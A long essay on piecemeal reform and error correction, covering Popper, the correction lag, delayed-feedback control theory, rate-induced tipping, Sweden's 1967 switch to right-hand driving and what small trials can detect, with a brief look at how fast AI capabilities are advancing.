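# Speed, scale and reversibility as conditions for correcting errors step by step

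## Piecemeal reform and what it takes for granted

Piecemeal reform changes institutions in steps. Reformers make a change, compare the results with what they expected, and correct their mistakes before going further. Political scientists also call it incrementalism. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) gave it its best-known defence, under the name "piecemeal social engineering". He contrasted it with "utopian" engineering, the attempt to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint.

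People usually picture piecemeal change as small, slow and easy to undo, but a change can have one of these properties without the others. It matters which of them correcting errors depends on, because some changes will be large and fast whatever anyone prefers. The spread of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may be one such change.

### Popper's case

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper based his case for piecemeal reform on the limits of human foresight. He agreed with Marx that utopian plans never turn out as their makers conceived them, because "hardly any social action ever produces precisely the result expected". He took this as an argument against blueprints but not against reform, since a reformer who moves in steps can change his views while he acts. He often compared politics with engineering. Even with an expert's drawing, few manufacturers would put a new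 engine into production without first building a model and adjusting it bit by bit.

Every reform has unintended effects, and Popper thought that these multiply as the reform grows. He gave his reasons in *The Poverty of Historicism* (published as articles in 1944 and as a book in 1957). One was what he called the human factor, meaning that the people who staff every institution do not behave as its designer requires. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he expected a planner who remakes everything at once to meet so many surprises that he ends up improvising, which Popper called "unplanned planning". The planner could instead remake the people to fit the plan, but this makes it impossible to test whether the plan works, because he can then blame any unhappiness with the new society on citizens who have not yet adapted.

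The last step of the argument is that people can learn from a mistake only if they can trace it to its cause. If a government reorganises its farms, its currency and its schools in one year and people go hungry in the next, nobody can say with confidence which measure was to blame. Popper's piecemeal engineer therefore compares expected with achieved results at each step and refuses any reform so complex that he can no longer "disentangle causes and effects". Popper also favoured piecemeal reform for a political reason. Wholesale planning concentrates power, and rulers who are fully committed to a plan tend to silence the critics who could have told them what was going wrong.

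Popper also argued against starting from a clean slate, as Plato's philosopher-rulers insist on doing before they design the ideal city. He replied that reformers, their plans and their standards of decency are all part of the society they want to wipe away, and that society has to keep functioning while they work. Even if they succeeded, they would have no experience of the new society and would make many mistakes, which they could remove only by a long series of small adjustments. Anyone who accepts small adjustments only after starting afresh therefore has to explain why the fresh start was needed. Popper's example was Soviet Russia. After the economic breakdown under "war communism", Lenin brought back money, markets, unequal incomes and, for a time, private enterprise. Popper regarded this New Economic Policy as piecemeal engineering by people who had no theory of it.

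### Size or caution

It is less clear than Popper's reputation suggests whether he objected to large reforms or to reckless ones. Much of his wording is about size. He wanted institutions reformed "little by little", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes him to mean small-scale work on one institution at a time. According to the dictionary entry *piecemeal social engineering*, Popper thought reform was rational only if it was "small-scale, incremental, and continuously amended". The entry lists these three features as if they always went together.

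Yet in *The Poverty of Historicism* Popper wrote that he had put "no limits to the scope of a piecemeal approach". He distinguished the piecemeal engineer, who keeps an open mind about how far a reform should go, from the utopian, who has decided beforehand that a complete reconstruction is possible and necessary. According to Knowt's *Popper 1944*, a set of anonymous study notes, he let piecemeal reform reach as far as the constitution, and even the class structure of society, and said that the two methods differ in caution and preparedness for surprises. The notes are weak evidence alone, but they fit the sentences from Popper that Cornelissen (2014) reproduces in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*.

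Even Popper's objections to the size of reforms are provisional. He wrote that we must proceed little by little "until we have more experience", and that the knowledge for large-scale engineering does not exist "at present". Cornelissen concludes from these phrases that if more experience could one day justify a large plan, piecemeal and large-scale engineering do not differ in principle, and only the success of the experiment shows which plans were sound.

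That criticism seems right, and it helps clarify what Popper's limit applies to. The notes on Knowt list the experiments he regarded as piecemeal, among them new sales taxes, new types of insurance and policies against the trade cycle. A national sales tax affects everybody who buys anything, but it is piecemeal because officials can say in advance what it should do and check afterwards whether it did. A thorough reorganisation of one hospital, with new staff, new wards and new software in the same month, might fail the same test. Popper cared about size mainly because large reforms usually involve many connected changes whose effects are hard to separate, not because they affect many people.

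Reformers' outlook is a poor basis for judging a reform, though, because outsiders cannot easily observe it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which draws on a biographical study, Popper still considered the early Soviet experiments piecemeal when he was writing these works. He later became a firm opponent of the Soviet system. It is easier to examine what reformers have to be able to do.

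### The correction loop

Piecemeal reformers must be able to act, notice an error, decide what to do about it, undo or repair the change, and try again. Each step in this correction loop needs something that the others do not supply.

Piecemeal reform requires a stated expectation, because a ministry that never wrote down what its reform was for has nothing to compare the results with. Each change also needs to be distinct enough from everything else going on that its effects stand out.

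Errors get noticed only if the harm appears while somebody is still looking and people are free to report it. People also need some agreement about what counts as a harm, which is one reason Popper told reformers to fight concrete evils such as poverty, unemployment and war rather than pursue an ideal society. He thought suffering was comparatively easy to establish and that more people would agree to fight it. Cornelissen objects that this preference is itself a moral judgement, which Popper's scientific idea of reason cannot justify. The objection matters in practice because correction can stall at this stage if citizens disagree about whether an outcome is a failure, even when they have all the figures.

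To decide on a correction, someone must have both the authority and a motive to change course. Popper's theory of democracy concerns this step. He thought it more useful to ask how people can stop bad rulers from doing too much damage than to ask who should rule, and he valued elections because they let citizens dismiss a government without bloodshed. He preferred two-party systems because he thought they let voters see whom to blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in the United States one party seldom holds the presidency and both chambers of Congress, so blame is often hard to place there too.

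A change is easiest to undo when people have a fallback, meaning an older method or capacity kept in working order. Without one, they must rebuild the earlier state, which tends to get harder over time as people, investments and laws adapt to the change, a process called entrenchment. Some damage, called residual harm, will remain in any case. Lenin could restore the markets, for example, but he could not undo what people had suffered without them.

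Trying again after a failed reform takes money, patience and people who remember what went wrong. Popper's canvas-cleaners fail here because each time they are disappointed, they wipe out the society they have just built, along with whatever it taught them, and they could go on doing this forever.

The correction lag is the time from the start of a harm until the response takes effect, including noticing the harm, deciding what to do and making the repair. Popper hardly discussed this lag. He could assume, as most writers on reform have, that the world would not change much while reformers were deciding.

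### Four properties

Four properties of a change affect whether people can complete the loop, and ordinary life offers examples in which they come apart.

Speed is how much a change grows or spreads per unit of time. A family that repaints its kitchen in an afternoon has made a fast change, but a small one, and it can put the old colour back the following weekend.

Scale is how many people, places or systems a change affects at once. A large-scale change can still be reversible. When a country puts its clocks forward for the summer, the change affects everyone there on the same night, and the country reverses it in the autumn.

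Reversibility is how fully and quickly people can restore the earlier state, and how much money and effort that takes. A small, slow change can still be hard to reverse. A gardener who fells an old oak changes only one garden, but even if the work takes a month, nobody now living will see a tree like it on that spot again.

Containment is a limit on how far an error can spread. In a house with circuit breakers, a short circuit can ruin a toaster beyond repair in a fraction of a second while the lights upstairs stay on.

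Scale and containment are the easiest pair to confuse. Scale is the number of people a change directly affects, and containment is how well its errors are kept from spreading. A campfire in a dry forest is small but uncontained. A new menu in every school in the country reaches millions of children, but a spoiled meal in one canteen makes nobody ill in the next town. As the political scientist Charles Lindblom pointed out, a quick series of small steps can change a society faster than a rare large reform. A small first trial can also miss harms that appear only when many people take part.

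"Little by little" combines several pieces of advice. A reformer who follows it may be limiting the number of people exposed, slowing the change to allow time to notice errors, or keeping the change reversible. If conditions rule out one of these, it helps to know whether the others can substitute for it.

### The objection from American health care

A sceptic can accept Popper's whole argument and reply that real governments seldom correct their errors in the way he describes. In 2024 a writer on the economics website Econlib made this point about American health care, drawing on *We've Got You Covered* by the economists Amy Finkelstein and Liran Einav. In their history, legislators passed a policy to deal with a problem, then new policies to deal with the problems it caused, and so on, without any utopian blueprint. The Econlib writer contrasts the result with the Porsche 911, which engineers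 have refined for fifty years without starting over, and compares it to a house whose unskilled owner keeps building on his own bad repairs. Finkelstein and Einav conclude that further patching is hopeless and that the country should rebuild the system from scratch.

The Econlib writer borrows an explanation from the journalist David Epstein, who distinguishes "kind" from "wicked" learning environments. In a kind environment, feedback is quick and accurate and the rules stay the same, so even very hard engineering improves with practice. In a wicked one, feedback is late, wrong or absent, and lessons from one year may not apply the next. Social policy is mostly wicked. Even good feedback would not be enough, because someone must also gain by acting on it. A shopkeeper responds to a price without knowing why it changed, but an official who learns that a programme is failing may have good reason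 to leave it alone.

Popper's reply, from the passage on canvas-cleaning, is still the best one. A rebuilt health system would open in the same wicked environment with less experience behind it, and the same legislature would have to correct its mistakes. The Econlib writer partly concedes this, since he calls both wholesale and piecemeal reform "wicked" and finds Finkelstein and Einav's proposals unconvincing. If governments are bad at noticing and undoing their errors, that counts against both methods, but more heavily against wholesale reform, which depends more on being right the first time.

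A further reply is that the history, as Finkelstein and Einav tell it, follows only half of Popper's method. Legislators acted many times, but they responded to failure far more by adding policies than by withdrawing them. This long series of modest steps produced a system so intricate that causes became hard to trace, which is the condition Popper told reformers to avoid.

This second reply needs care, because if every failed run of small reforms turns out not to have been truly piecemeal, nothing could count against the method. Popper held that a theory is scientific only if experience could refute it, so he was badly placed to defend the method that way. A safer claim is that working in steps helps where people receive usable feedback and have a reason to act on it, though the steps themselves guarantee neither. Finkelstein and Einav's proposal to replace the arrangements of one sector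 might even fit the method understood this way. A simpler system might be easier to correct than the present complicated one, provided its designers expected surprises and kept the means of dealing with them.

### The AI question

Popper's reformer is usually a government that chooses when to act. An AI transition, meaning a period in which advanced AI changes the economy, science and government on a large scale, would not depend on such a choice. Companies develop and release the systems, and customers adopt them in many countries at once, while governments respond as they can. If nobody can keep the change slow or small, could people still correct their errors by designing each part of it to be reversible and to keep failures local?

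METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put the doubling at "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Doubling every four months would make task length grow eightfold in a year and, if the trend lasted, by a factor of about four thousand over a four-year term of office.

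The trend in task length may not last, and its most recent part is the least certain. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. Task length also measures what models can do in tests. Hospitals, firms and ministries may adopt the models much more slowly, so the figures are evidence that capabilities are advancing rapidly but do not show how fast society will change.

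One proposal would avoid the problem by having people settle as much as they can before they act. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophes that would end its prospects, then enter a "long reflection", in which it deliberates for as long as it needs to about what future to aim for before taking any irreversible step. Popper's reformers, by contrast, learn mainly by acting.

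## Speed measured against the time needed to respond

Reformers who learn by acting always learn late, and the cause of the harm keeps growing in the meantime. Whether a change is fast or slow therefore depends on how long it takes to correct errors.

### How far a change grows during the lag

If something doubles every D months and the correction lag is L months, it grows during the lag by a factor of

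2^(L/D)

When something doubles at a steady rate, its growth before a response takes effect is two raised to the number of doublings in that time. Suppose a new kind of software doubles its users every four months, and officials need a year to get from the first harm to an effective response. The number of users doubles three times in that year, so there are eight times as many when the response takes effect as when the harm began. If officials could respond within one month, there would be only about 1.2 times as many.

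A slower change can overshoot much further if the response takes longer. Suppose builders adopt a new insulating material and the amount in use doubles every two years. If it takes ten years for people to fall ill, doctors to trace the illness to the material and the government to ban it, the amount in use will have doubled five times, to 32 times what it was at the start. The material spreads at a sixth of the software's speed but overshoots four times as far.

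It also matters which part of the lag is long. Suppose the officials take nine of their twelve months to notice the harm, two to decide and one to act. If they decided overnight, the lag would fall to ten months and the software would still grow more than fivefold. If they instead noticed the harm within one month, the lag would fall to four months and the software would only double. Investigators can often date these stages afterwards, as they have for AI incidents in 2026.

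The formula tends to exaggerate over long lags, because growth slows once most people who want a product have it. It also gives only a ratio, which measures how far a mistake outgrows what people could see when it began. If only ten houses contained the material at the start, 32 times as many is still only 320 houses. The seriousness of the mistake depends on the starting size and on the harm each case does.

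### Why a stronger response does not make up for a late one

Control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system steady by measuring and adjusting it, gives reasons to doubt that officials who respond late can compensate by responding more forcefully. In *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) work through the simplest case before harder ones.

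Let y be the distance between a quantity and the level where it ought to be. Left alone, y grows at a rate r. A controller pushes back with a force proportional to y, and k is the strength of the push. If the controller acts on up-to-date readings, any k greater than r brings y back to zero. If every reading is T months old when the push takes effect, the quantity follows the equation

dy/dt = r·y(t) − k·y(t − T)

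If the controller now pushes weakly, based on an old, smaller reading, it may not keep up with the growth since then. If it pushes strongly, it keeps pushing after the quantity has returned to its proper level, because the readings still show the earlier excess, and so it drives the quantity too far the other way. It then reacts late to that error too, and the swings get larger.

For a given k, the longest delay that the controller can tolerate is arccos(r/k) divided by the square root of (k² − r²). Kunisch and Rodrigues show that this delay falls steadily as k rises. It is about 0.6/r when k is twice its minimum and about 0.28/r when k is five times its minimum. As k falls towards its minimum, the longest tolerable delay approaches 1/r but never reaches it. Proportional feedback can therefore stabilise the quantity only if rT is less than 1.

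A quantity growing at rate r doubles in about 0.69/r, so the lag has to stay below 1/r, or about 1.44 doubling times. For the software that doubles every four months, the limit is about 5.8 months, so the officials who respond in one month are well inside it and those who take a year are far outside it. For the building material, the limit is just under three years, so a government that takes ten years to respond is too slow. A quantity grows by a factor of about 2.7 during a lag of 1/r. If a problem can grow by more than that before the response takes effect, adjusting in proportion to the last reading will not stabilize it, however strong the adjustment.

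The result depends on the strong assumptions that a single quantity grows at a constant rate, the delay never changes, and the response is always the same multiple of one old reading. Some of the assumptions make control easier than it is in practice, because the controller has perfect measurements and unlimited strength. Others make it harder, because governments can do more than adjust their response. An effective ban, for example, stops the growth instead of offsetting it. The limit applies best to officials who adjust a policy a little at a time according to the latest figures, which is how people usually imagine a piecemeal reformer.

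*On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* (Middleton and Miller, 2007) examines whether a better control rule could escape the limit. It considers every controller whose rule stays the same over time and whose response scales with its readings. Because the delay may not be known in advance, each controller must cope with any delay from zero up to some maximum. Middleton and Miller prove that this maximum is finite if the system tends to grow exponentially or to swing without settling. Otherwise, it can be as long as the designer likes. A harm that accumulates without compounding therefore allows a much later response than one that compounds. Middleton and Miller also cite earlier work in which controllers with rules that vary over time escape the limit.

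Kunisch and Rodrigues overcome a known delay by prediction. Their controller estimates the present state, projects it forward to when the response will take effect, and adds the effects of responses already on their way. This approach is sensible for officials too, because they often react to last year's figures as if they were current. But any error in the estimate grows by the same factor as the problem. With a four-month doubling time and a one-year lag, an error in today's estimate is eight times as large when the response takes effect. The method also requires a good model of the growth, and Popper recommended working in steps because reformers seldom have such a model.

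### Small steps in quick succession

Keeping each step small may not leave enough time to respond, because small steps can add up to fast change. Lindblom, who gave incrementalism its classic defence in 1959, argued in 1979 that the speed of change is the size of the steps multiplied by their frequency. Big steps upset the political balance and so happen rarely. Small steps provoke less opposition, so governments can take many of them and ordinarily change policy faster that way. Davis summarises this argument in *Incrementalism (or muddling through)*.

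This is a good answer to people who think incrementalism must be timid, but it makes errors harder to correct. Suppose a city takes 2 per cent of its road space away from cars every month and needs a year to see the effect on traffic and shops. By the time the council learns what the first step did, it has taken eleven or twelve more. Each was small, but together they amount to a large change that nobody has tested. Their effects also overlap, so the council faces the difficulty Popper described of tracing a result to its cause.

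A council that waits for the result of each step before taking the next can take only one step per lag. Its top speed is the size of a step divided by the lag, which in this example is 2 per cent a year. To go faster and still learn from each step, it must take bigger steps, get results sooner, or try different steps in separate districts at the same time. Lindblom's formula is correct, but small steps protect people from large mistakes only if somebody can learn from one step before taking the next.

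Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, concluded that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning still held, and that incrementalism as a single strategy had almost disappeared. Its components, among them searching close to the present position and adapting repeatedly, were thriving in fields such as computer science and operations research. The lag between making a change and seeing its result would lead one to expect this pattern, though Bendor does not explain it that way. A computer program can often try a small change and measure the result in seconds, while a ministry may wait years.

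### Slowing the growth or shortening the lag

Halving the lag has the same effect on the growth factor as doubling the doubling time. Donella Meadows (1941–2001), an environmental scientist who studied how complex systems behave, thought slowing the growth was usually easier than shortening the lag.

In an essay on "leverage points", the places where a small effort can change a whole system, Meadows wrote that a delay matters relative to the speed of whatever the feedback is meant to control (the AYE Conference has a version online). Delays that are too long produce swings, which may fade, persist or grow depending on how much too long the delay is, as in the equation that Kunisch and Rodrigues study. If the system also has a danger point beyond which the damage is irreversible, the result is overshoot and collapse. Meadows also warned about delays that are too short, because people then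 overreact to every jump in the figures. Some delay is therefore useful, since it helps officials tell a trend from a passing fluctuation.

She thought shortening delays would be a powerful remedy if people could do it more often, but nobody can do much about how long a large factory takes to build, a child to grow up or a forest to mature. A summary of her essay *Leverage Points* quotes her conclusion that there is "more leverage in slowing the system down" so that technologies and prices can keep up. She also mentioned buffers, which are stocks that are large compared with their inflows and outflows, such as a full reservoir. A buffer gives people time to respond, but one that is too large makes the system inflexible.

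Meadows's examples support her advice to slow growth better than many others would. The lags that matter for correcting a policy are often partly physical, as when an illness takes years to develop, and partly a matter of habit. A ministry may collect figures once a year because it always has, or a committee may meet only every quarter. Offices can change such habits within months and at little expense. Slowing growth, by contrast, requires somebody who can control it, and often nobody can if many companies in several countries are competing. Meadows's chief example shows this difficulty, since she argued that the world needed much slower economic growth and complained that its leaders were pushing in the opposite direction. Her advice is sound where people can control growth, but elsewhere the lag may be the only thing they can change, even if it is harder to change in principle. Economists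 have tried to work out how much slowing is worthwhile with models of the best speed of adoption.

### Changes that outrun the thing they change

In some physical systems, even people who noticed and corrected mistakes instantly could not go as fast as they liked, so the correction lag is not the only reason speed matters. A waiter who walks across a room with a full glass of water will not spill it, but if he runs he probably will, even if he watches the glass the whole way.

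In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) give a mathematical account of such cases, which they call rate-induced tipping. Climate scientists had mostly explained tipping either by conditions passing a critical level at which a stable state stops being stable, or by random fluctuations pushing a system out of a state that is still stable. In rate-induced tipping, neither happens. The system has a stable resting point throughout, but outside conditions move that point faster than the system can follow.

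The basic model has three quantities. The drift is the speed at which the resting point moves. The recovery time is roughly how long the system takes to close most of a gap between itself and the resting point. The tipping radius is the largest gap from which the system still returns. When the drift is steady, the system trails the resting point by a constant distance, which in the simplest version is the drift multiplied by the recovery time. The system keeps up as long as this product is smaller than the tipping radius. Suppose the recovery time is three years and the tipping radius is five units. If the resting point moves one unit a year, the system trails by three units and is safe. If it moves two units a year, the system would have to trail by six, so it tips on the way, even if the resting point starts and ends in the same places in both cases.

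Ashwin and colleagues give an example in which a quantity x changes at the rate (x + λ)² − μ, where μ is a fixed positive number and λ is an outside condition. If λ rises at a constant rate r, then y = x + λ changes at the rate y² − μ + r. When r is greater than μ, this rate is always positive, so y has no resting point and grows without limit. The speed of the rise causes this, because x has a stable resting point at every fixed value of λ. In a simple model of the Earth's energy balance, they also found that the climate could tip because of the rate of change alone.

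This is an exception to the idea that speed matters only through people's reaction time, though a narrower one than it may seem. The change still has to outpace the system's own recovery. Noticing the trouble quickly helps only if people can also slow the drift before the gap becomes too wide. Careful trials may also miss the danger, because no problem will appear if a trial moves conditions slowly to the new level and holds them there. On the other hand, in the one-dimensional model a shift whose total size is smaller than the tipping radius is safe at any speed. Tipping also need not be permanent. In one of the examples, the system makes a long excursion but always returns in the end to its single resting state.

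It is less clear how far this applies to societies. A labour market may have something like a recovery time. Workers who lose their jobs a few hundred at a time can retrain or move, while the same losses within one year may ruin a town that would otherwise have adapted. But Ashwin and colleagues worked with equations and a climate model, and their criterion requires clear resting points and measurable radii, which societies lack. Their result is a reason to ask how quickly people and institutions adapt, as well as how quickly officials notice mistakes, but it does not provide a figure.

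### Deliberation that people cannot hurry

Some writers on democracy make a similar objection about the time decisions take. Part of the correction lag is public argument, and if a decision needs that argument to be good or legitimate, people lose something by cutting it short.

In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the political theorist William Scheuerman described a "temporal misfit" between liberal democracy and social acceleration, the speeding up of technology, the economy and everyday life. Saward (2015), in *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'*, sets this claim beside similar ones by the sociologist Hartmut Rosa and the political theorist Sheldon Wolin. Rosa and Wolin argue that democracy needs time for extensive deliberation and for mediating between people with different interests, while markets and technology leave politics less and less time. Scheuerman's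 later *Time and the Separation of Powers* (2024) examines what theorists of the division of government into legislature, executive and courts assumed about time.

Some of the slowness is intentional. The Brooklyn Rail (2017) distinguishes slowness designed into democracy from slowness that is a symptom of democracy breaking down. It traces the first kind to the council of ancient Athens and to Aristotle, who thought deliberation was slow by nature. On that view, impatience is fair when an assembly is slow because it has stopped deliberating. The chapter *Time and Democratic Deliberation* says critics confuse the pace of deliberation with how long it lasts, and that slow deliberation can still reach a conclusion.

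These distinctions matter for the correction loop because a legislature's delay usually includes both waiting and deliberation. A bill may wait eight months for a slot in the timetable and then get two days of debate. The wait could be cut without reducing deliberation, but shortening the debate might reduce it. Deliberation takes some minimum time, and the faster a change doubles, the more times it doubles during that minimum.

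Saward objects that speed alone is a poor guide to whether a state can steer a process. Governments can regulate some rapid investment decisions, but many have failed to manage population ageing and global warming, which are slow. He adds that politicians can shape the timing of politics as well as work within it. For example, a mayor may promise the public an immediate answer while she consults widely behind the scenes. Saward concludes that the relationship between democracy and speed depends on the case.

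Saward's examples of slow trends count against the view that slowness makes a problem manageable, but they fit the ratio well. Warming is slow, but the response has been slower. The growth formula covers only part of what "it all depends" on, since Saward is also right that a government finds it harder to steer what lies partly outside its borders. The evidence on all sides is thin. In *SLOMODEMO proposal*, a plan for new research, Van Kersbergen says that the theory of social acceleration lacks causal and empirical precision, and that studies of democracy pay too little attention to whether policies solve problems.

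Delay also harms people, and Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* even says that a sluggish response to a pandemic would amount to a crime. Speed and debate conflict less if people can debate before the emergency. A parliament can decide in advance what will count as a failure, who may act on it and for how long, so that officials can respond quickly with authority that came from slow debate. Sometimes a country debates a change for decades and then carries it out within hours. Nobody can settle everything in advance, however, because some harms will surprise everyone.

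### Sweden changes sides

On Sunday 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. The country had about 8 million people and 2 million motor vehicles. According to Popular Science, drivers had to stop at 4:50 in the morning, cross to the other side, wait ten minutes and drive on. The change was extreme in both speed and scale, affecting every road user in the country within minutes. No slower version would have been safer, because a trial in which a tenth of drivers kept right would have put them in the path of the rest.

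Sweden could not safely rehearse its change from driving on the left to driving on the right. *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, written soon afterwards by the American highway official David Baldwin, reports that the planners used simulations to test whether drivers should practise on the right in advance. Drivers who went from left to right and back to left made more mistakes than drivers who had stayed on the left, so the planners decided against early training. Practising in small doses normally makes a change safer, but it would have made this one more dangerous.

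Sweden's quick switch to driving on the right depended on years of preparation. Members of parliament had discussed the idea for at least forty years, and in 1955, 83 per cent of voters rejected it. Parliament approved it in May 1963 by almost six to one, leaving more than four years to prepare. Workers put up or replaced about 220,000 signs and altered some 800 traffic signals. They painted the new road markings in white beside the old yellow ones, and drivers were told to follow the yellow until the switch. Bus operators rebuilt or replaced most of the country's buses. The change cost about 600 million kronor, or 120 million dollars, nearly all from a special tax on vehicles. Traffic stopped for only five hours in most of the country, but for 28 hours in Stockholm.

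The planners also arranged to notice and limit mistakes. They lowered the speed limits, for example from 50 to 40 kilometres an hour in towns, and said they would keep the lower limits for as long as accident figures showed they were needed. Nearly 150,000 volunteers stood at busy crossings. By the end of October the authorities had raised the limits on motorways and country roads, so it took them weeks to check the results and adjust. Mistakes were also less dangerous because the change stopped growing once everybody drove on the right. Bad planning would have caused extra accidents every day until somebody fixed it, but the daily number would not have kept doubling while officials looked for the cause.

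The early results were good. Popular Science reported 157 accidents on the day of the switch, far fewer than on a normal day. Baldwin found that over the first two months fatal accidents were well below the usual rate for the season and total accidents were about average, but injuries involving bicycles and mopeds were above average in the first few weeks. Old habits took longer to change. The average driver lapsed into driving on the left at least once, and about twice as many pedestrians as before looked the wrong way first. Even so, in a poll nearly two months after the switch, 57 per cent of Swedes were in favour and 20 per cent were against.

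It is less certain that the switch made the roads permanently safer. Deaths fell from 1,313 in 1965 to 1,077 in 1967, though Swedes drove on the right for only the last four months of 1967. The Adam Smith Institute's *When Sweden switched driving lanes* reports that motor insurance claims fell by 40 per cent at first, that accidents returned to their earlier level within six weeks, and that the gain had disappeared by 1969. It concludes that the safety gains did not justify the cost of the switch. But the number of cars was rising, and Popular Science notes that deaths per car kept falling. It also cites the economist Felix Rösel, who estimates that an earlier switch could have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966. Most Swedes already had cars with the steering wheel on the left, which gave them a poor view of oncoming traffic when they drove on the left.

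Rösel's estimate is better evidence on this question than the raw counts, because he tried to separate the effect of switching sides from the effects of lower speeds and other measures. This is difficult because the planners introduced new speed limits, a new right-of-way rule and, in Stockholm, a new traffic-flow plan at the same time as the switch. Baldwin thought it might be impossible to isolate the effect of right-hand driving in the capital. This is the confusion of causes that Popper warned about. It mattered less in Sweden than it might have elsewhere, since the rest of continental Europe already drove on the right and the planners knew that doing so worked.

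Sweden's delay also made the switch more expensive. Baldwin lists official cost estimates of 16 million kronor in 1943, 27 million in 1946, 215 million in 1959 and finally about 600 million. The estimate grew about 37-fold over 24 years, doubling roughly every four and a half years. Inflation probably explains part of the rise, and growing traffic much of the rest.

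## Scale and what small trials cannot show

Sweden's planners had to move all the country's traffic to the other side of the road at once, but most reformers can start with a small group. Starting small limits the harm a mistake can do. If a new medicine injures one patient in a hundred, giving it to 1,000 people injures about ten, and giving it to 10 million injures about 100,000. A small trial also leaves most people as they were, so researchers can compare them with the people in the trial to see what the change did. When a whole country changes at once, officials can only compare it with its own past, and much else will have changed since then.

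Causes are easier to trace if reformers change few things at a time, as Popper advised. Trying a reform on few people mainly limits the damage, but it also limits what anyone can learn. In *Social Reform in a Complex World*, Barrett (2020) argues that the results of small experiments may not hold for a whole society, so he suggests trying modest changes on a large scale. Such a change has a comparison group if some regions keep the old arrangement.

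### What a trial without accidents proves

Suppose a change harms each person with probability p, independently of everyone else. The chance that all n people in a trial escape harm is

(1 − p)^n

If a change harms one person in 1,000, a trial of 300 people has about a 74 per cent chance of showing no harm. When a trial of n people shows no harm, statisticians calculate the rate of harm, p, at which that result would occur only 5 per cent of the time. The chance of seeing no harm is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, p is about 3/n. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of harm, because at any higher rate fewer than one trial in twenty would show no harm.

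| People exposed, none harmed | Highest rate not ruled out | People harmed at that rate among 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

A trial needs about 30,000 people, none of them harmed, to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. If one person is harmed, the upper bound on the rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of people in the trial, and ruling out the same rate takes about 47,000 people.

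Even these numbers are enough only if researchers can tell which cases of harm the change caused. Suppose a new shift pattern causes one extra heart attack per 1,000 workers each year, on top of the ten that would have happened anyway. If researchers could identify the extra heart attacks, 3,000 workers would be enough to rule out that rate. Because they can't, they need roughly 160,000 workers on the new pattern and as many on the old one to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual standard of evidence.

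The rule also applies only to independent exposures. If 30,000 pupils in 30 schools use a new timetable and no school falls into disorder, the sample size for school disorder is 30, and the upper bound on its rate is about one school in ten.

Enrolling more people in a trial does not help detect a harm that takes longer to appear than the trial lasts. If a harm takes five years to appear, a one-year trial will find no cases, even with 10 million people. More people can make up for a shorter trial when the harm occurs at a steady rate. In that case, watching 30,000 people for one year provides as much evidence as watching 3,000 for ten.

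### Thresholds and projects that cannot be divided

Some changes have no visible effect below a certain size, and others have none for a long time. Goodin and Waldner (1979) raised both problems as objections to incrementalism in *Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking at All*. A trial below the threshold can miss a benefit or a harm, so reformers may abandon a good idea or adopt a bad one.

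Suppose each person with a disease infects four others on average when nobody is immune. Once more than three quarters of the population are immune, each case infects fewer than one other person on average and the epidemic dies out. A vaccine trial on 1,000 volunteers scattered across a large city can show that the vaccine protects them, but not that the disease will disappear. Because the threshold is a share of the population, researchers could reach it by vaccinating nearly everyone in an isolated village of 1,000 people. Small trials are harder to design for a change that needs a large absolute number of people, such as a stock exchange.

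Delayed harms are easier to find if people understand how they develop. Doctors who know that a certain dust scars the lungs years before it causes breathlessness can look for the scars. This supports Goodin's argument in *Political Theory and Public Policy* against making policy by trial and error without theory. But reformers often run trials because they have no reliable theory, and then they do not know which early signs to look for. In *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism*, Lustick (1980) treated such difficulties as limits on the step-by-step method and described four conditions that make it less useful for coping with uncertainty.

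Other projects achieve nothing below a minimum size. Schulman (1975), in *Nonincremental Policy Making*, argued that political scientists had overlooked a class of "indivisible" policies, which governments cannot provide in portions. His main case was manned space exploration, where a government that pays only a tenth of the cost of a moon landing gets no landing.

Yet American engineers did work towards the Moon in steps. They sent up one astronaut at a time in the Mercury programme and two in Gemini, and they flew Apollo crews around the Moon before landing one on it. At each stage they could find and correct faults in the rockets and procedures. They could not learn from these stages whether the landing would be worth its cost, because its main benefits came only at the end. Engineers can test the parts of an indivisible project separately, but people may learn that the whole project is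 a mistake only after paying for it. Such projects are also large mainly in money and commitment. An Apollo flight carried three people, so an accident in space could kill very few, however much the programme cost.

### Trials and settled effects

In *The Possibility of Rational Politics* (1987), the social theorist Jon Elster compared piecemeal reform to climbing a hill by taking every step that leads upwards and stopping when the next one leads down. He agreed that this is a good way to avoid disasters, but argued that it can leave people at the top of a low hill, because the way to a much better arrangement may first lead down. He examined three ways of taking small steps: introducing a package one measure at a time, trying a reform in a few institutions, and judging a reform's long-term effects by its short-term ones.

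Measures in a package may work only together. Suppose one measure alone makes people worse off by two units, another alone by one, and both together make them better off by five. Reformers who try each separately will withdraw both and never discover the gain. The economic theory of the second best, which Elster and Barrett both cite, is a formal version of this point. If a market falls short of several conditions for efficiency, meeting one more may make people better off, worse off or neither. This is a good argument against introducing the measures separately, but it does not rule out small trials, because one town could try both together while other towns tried one each.

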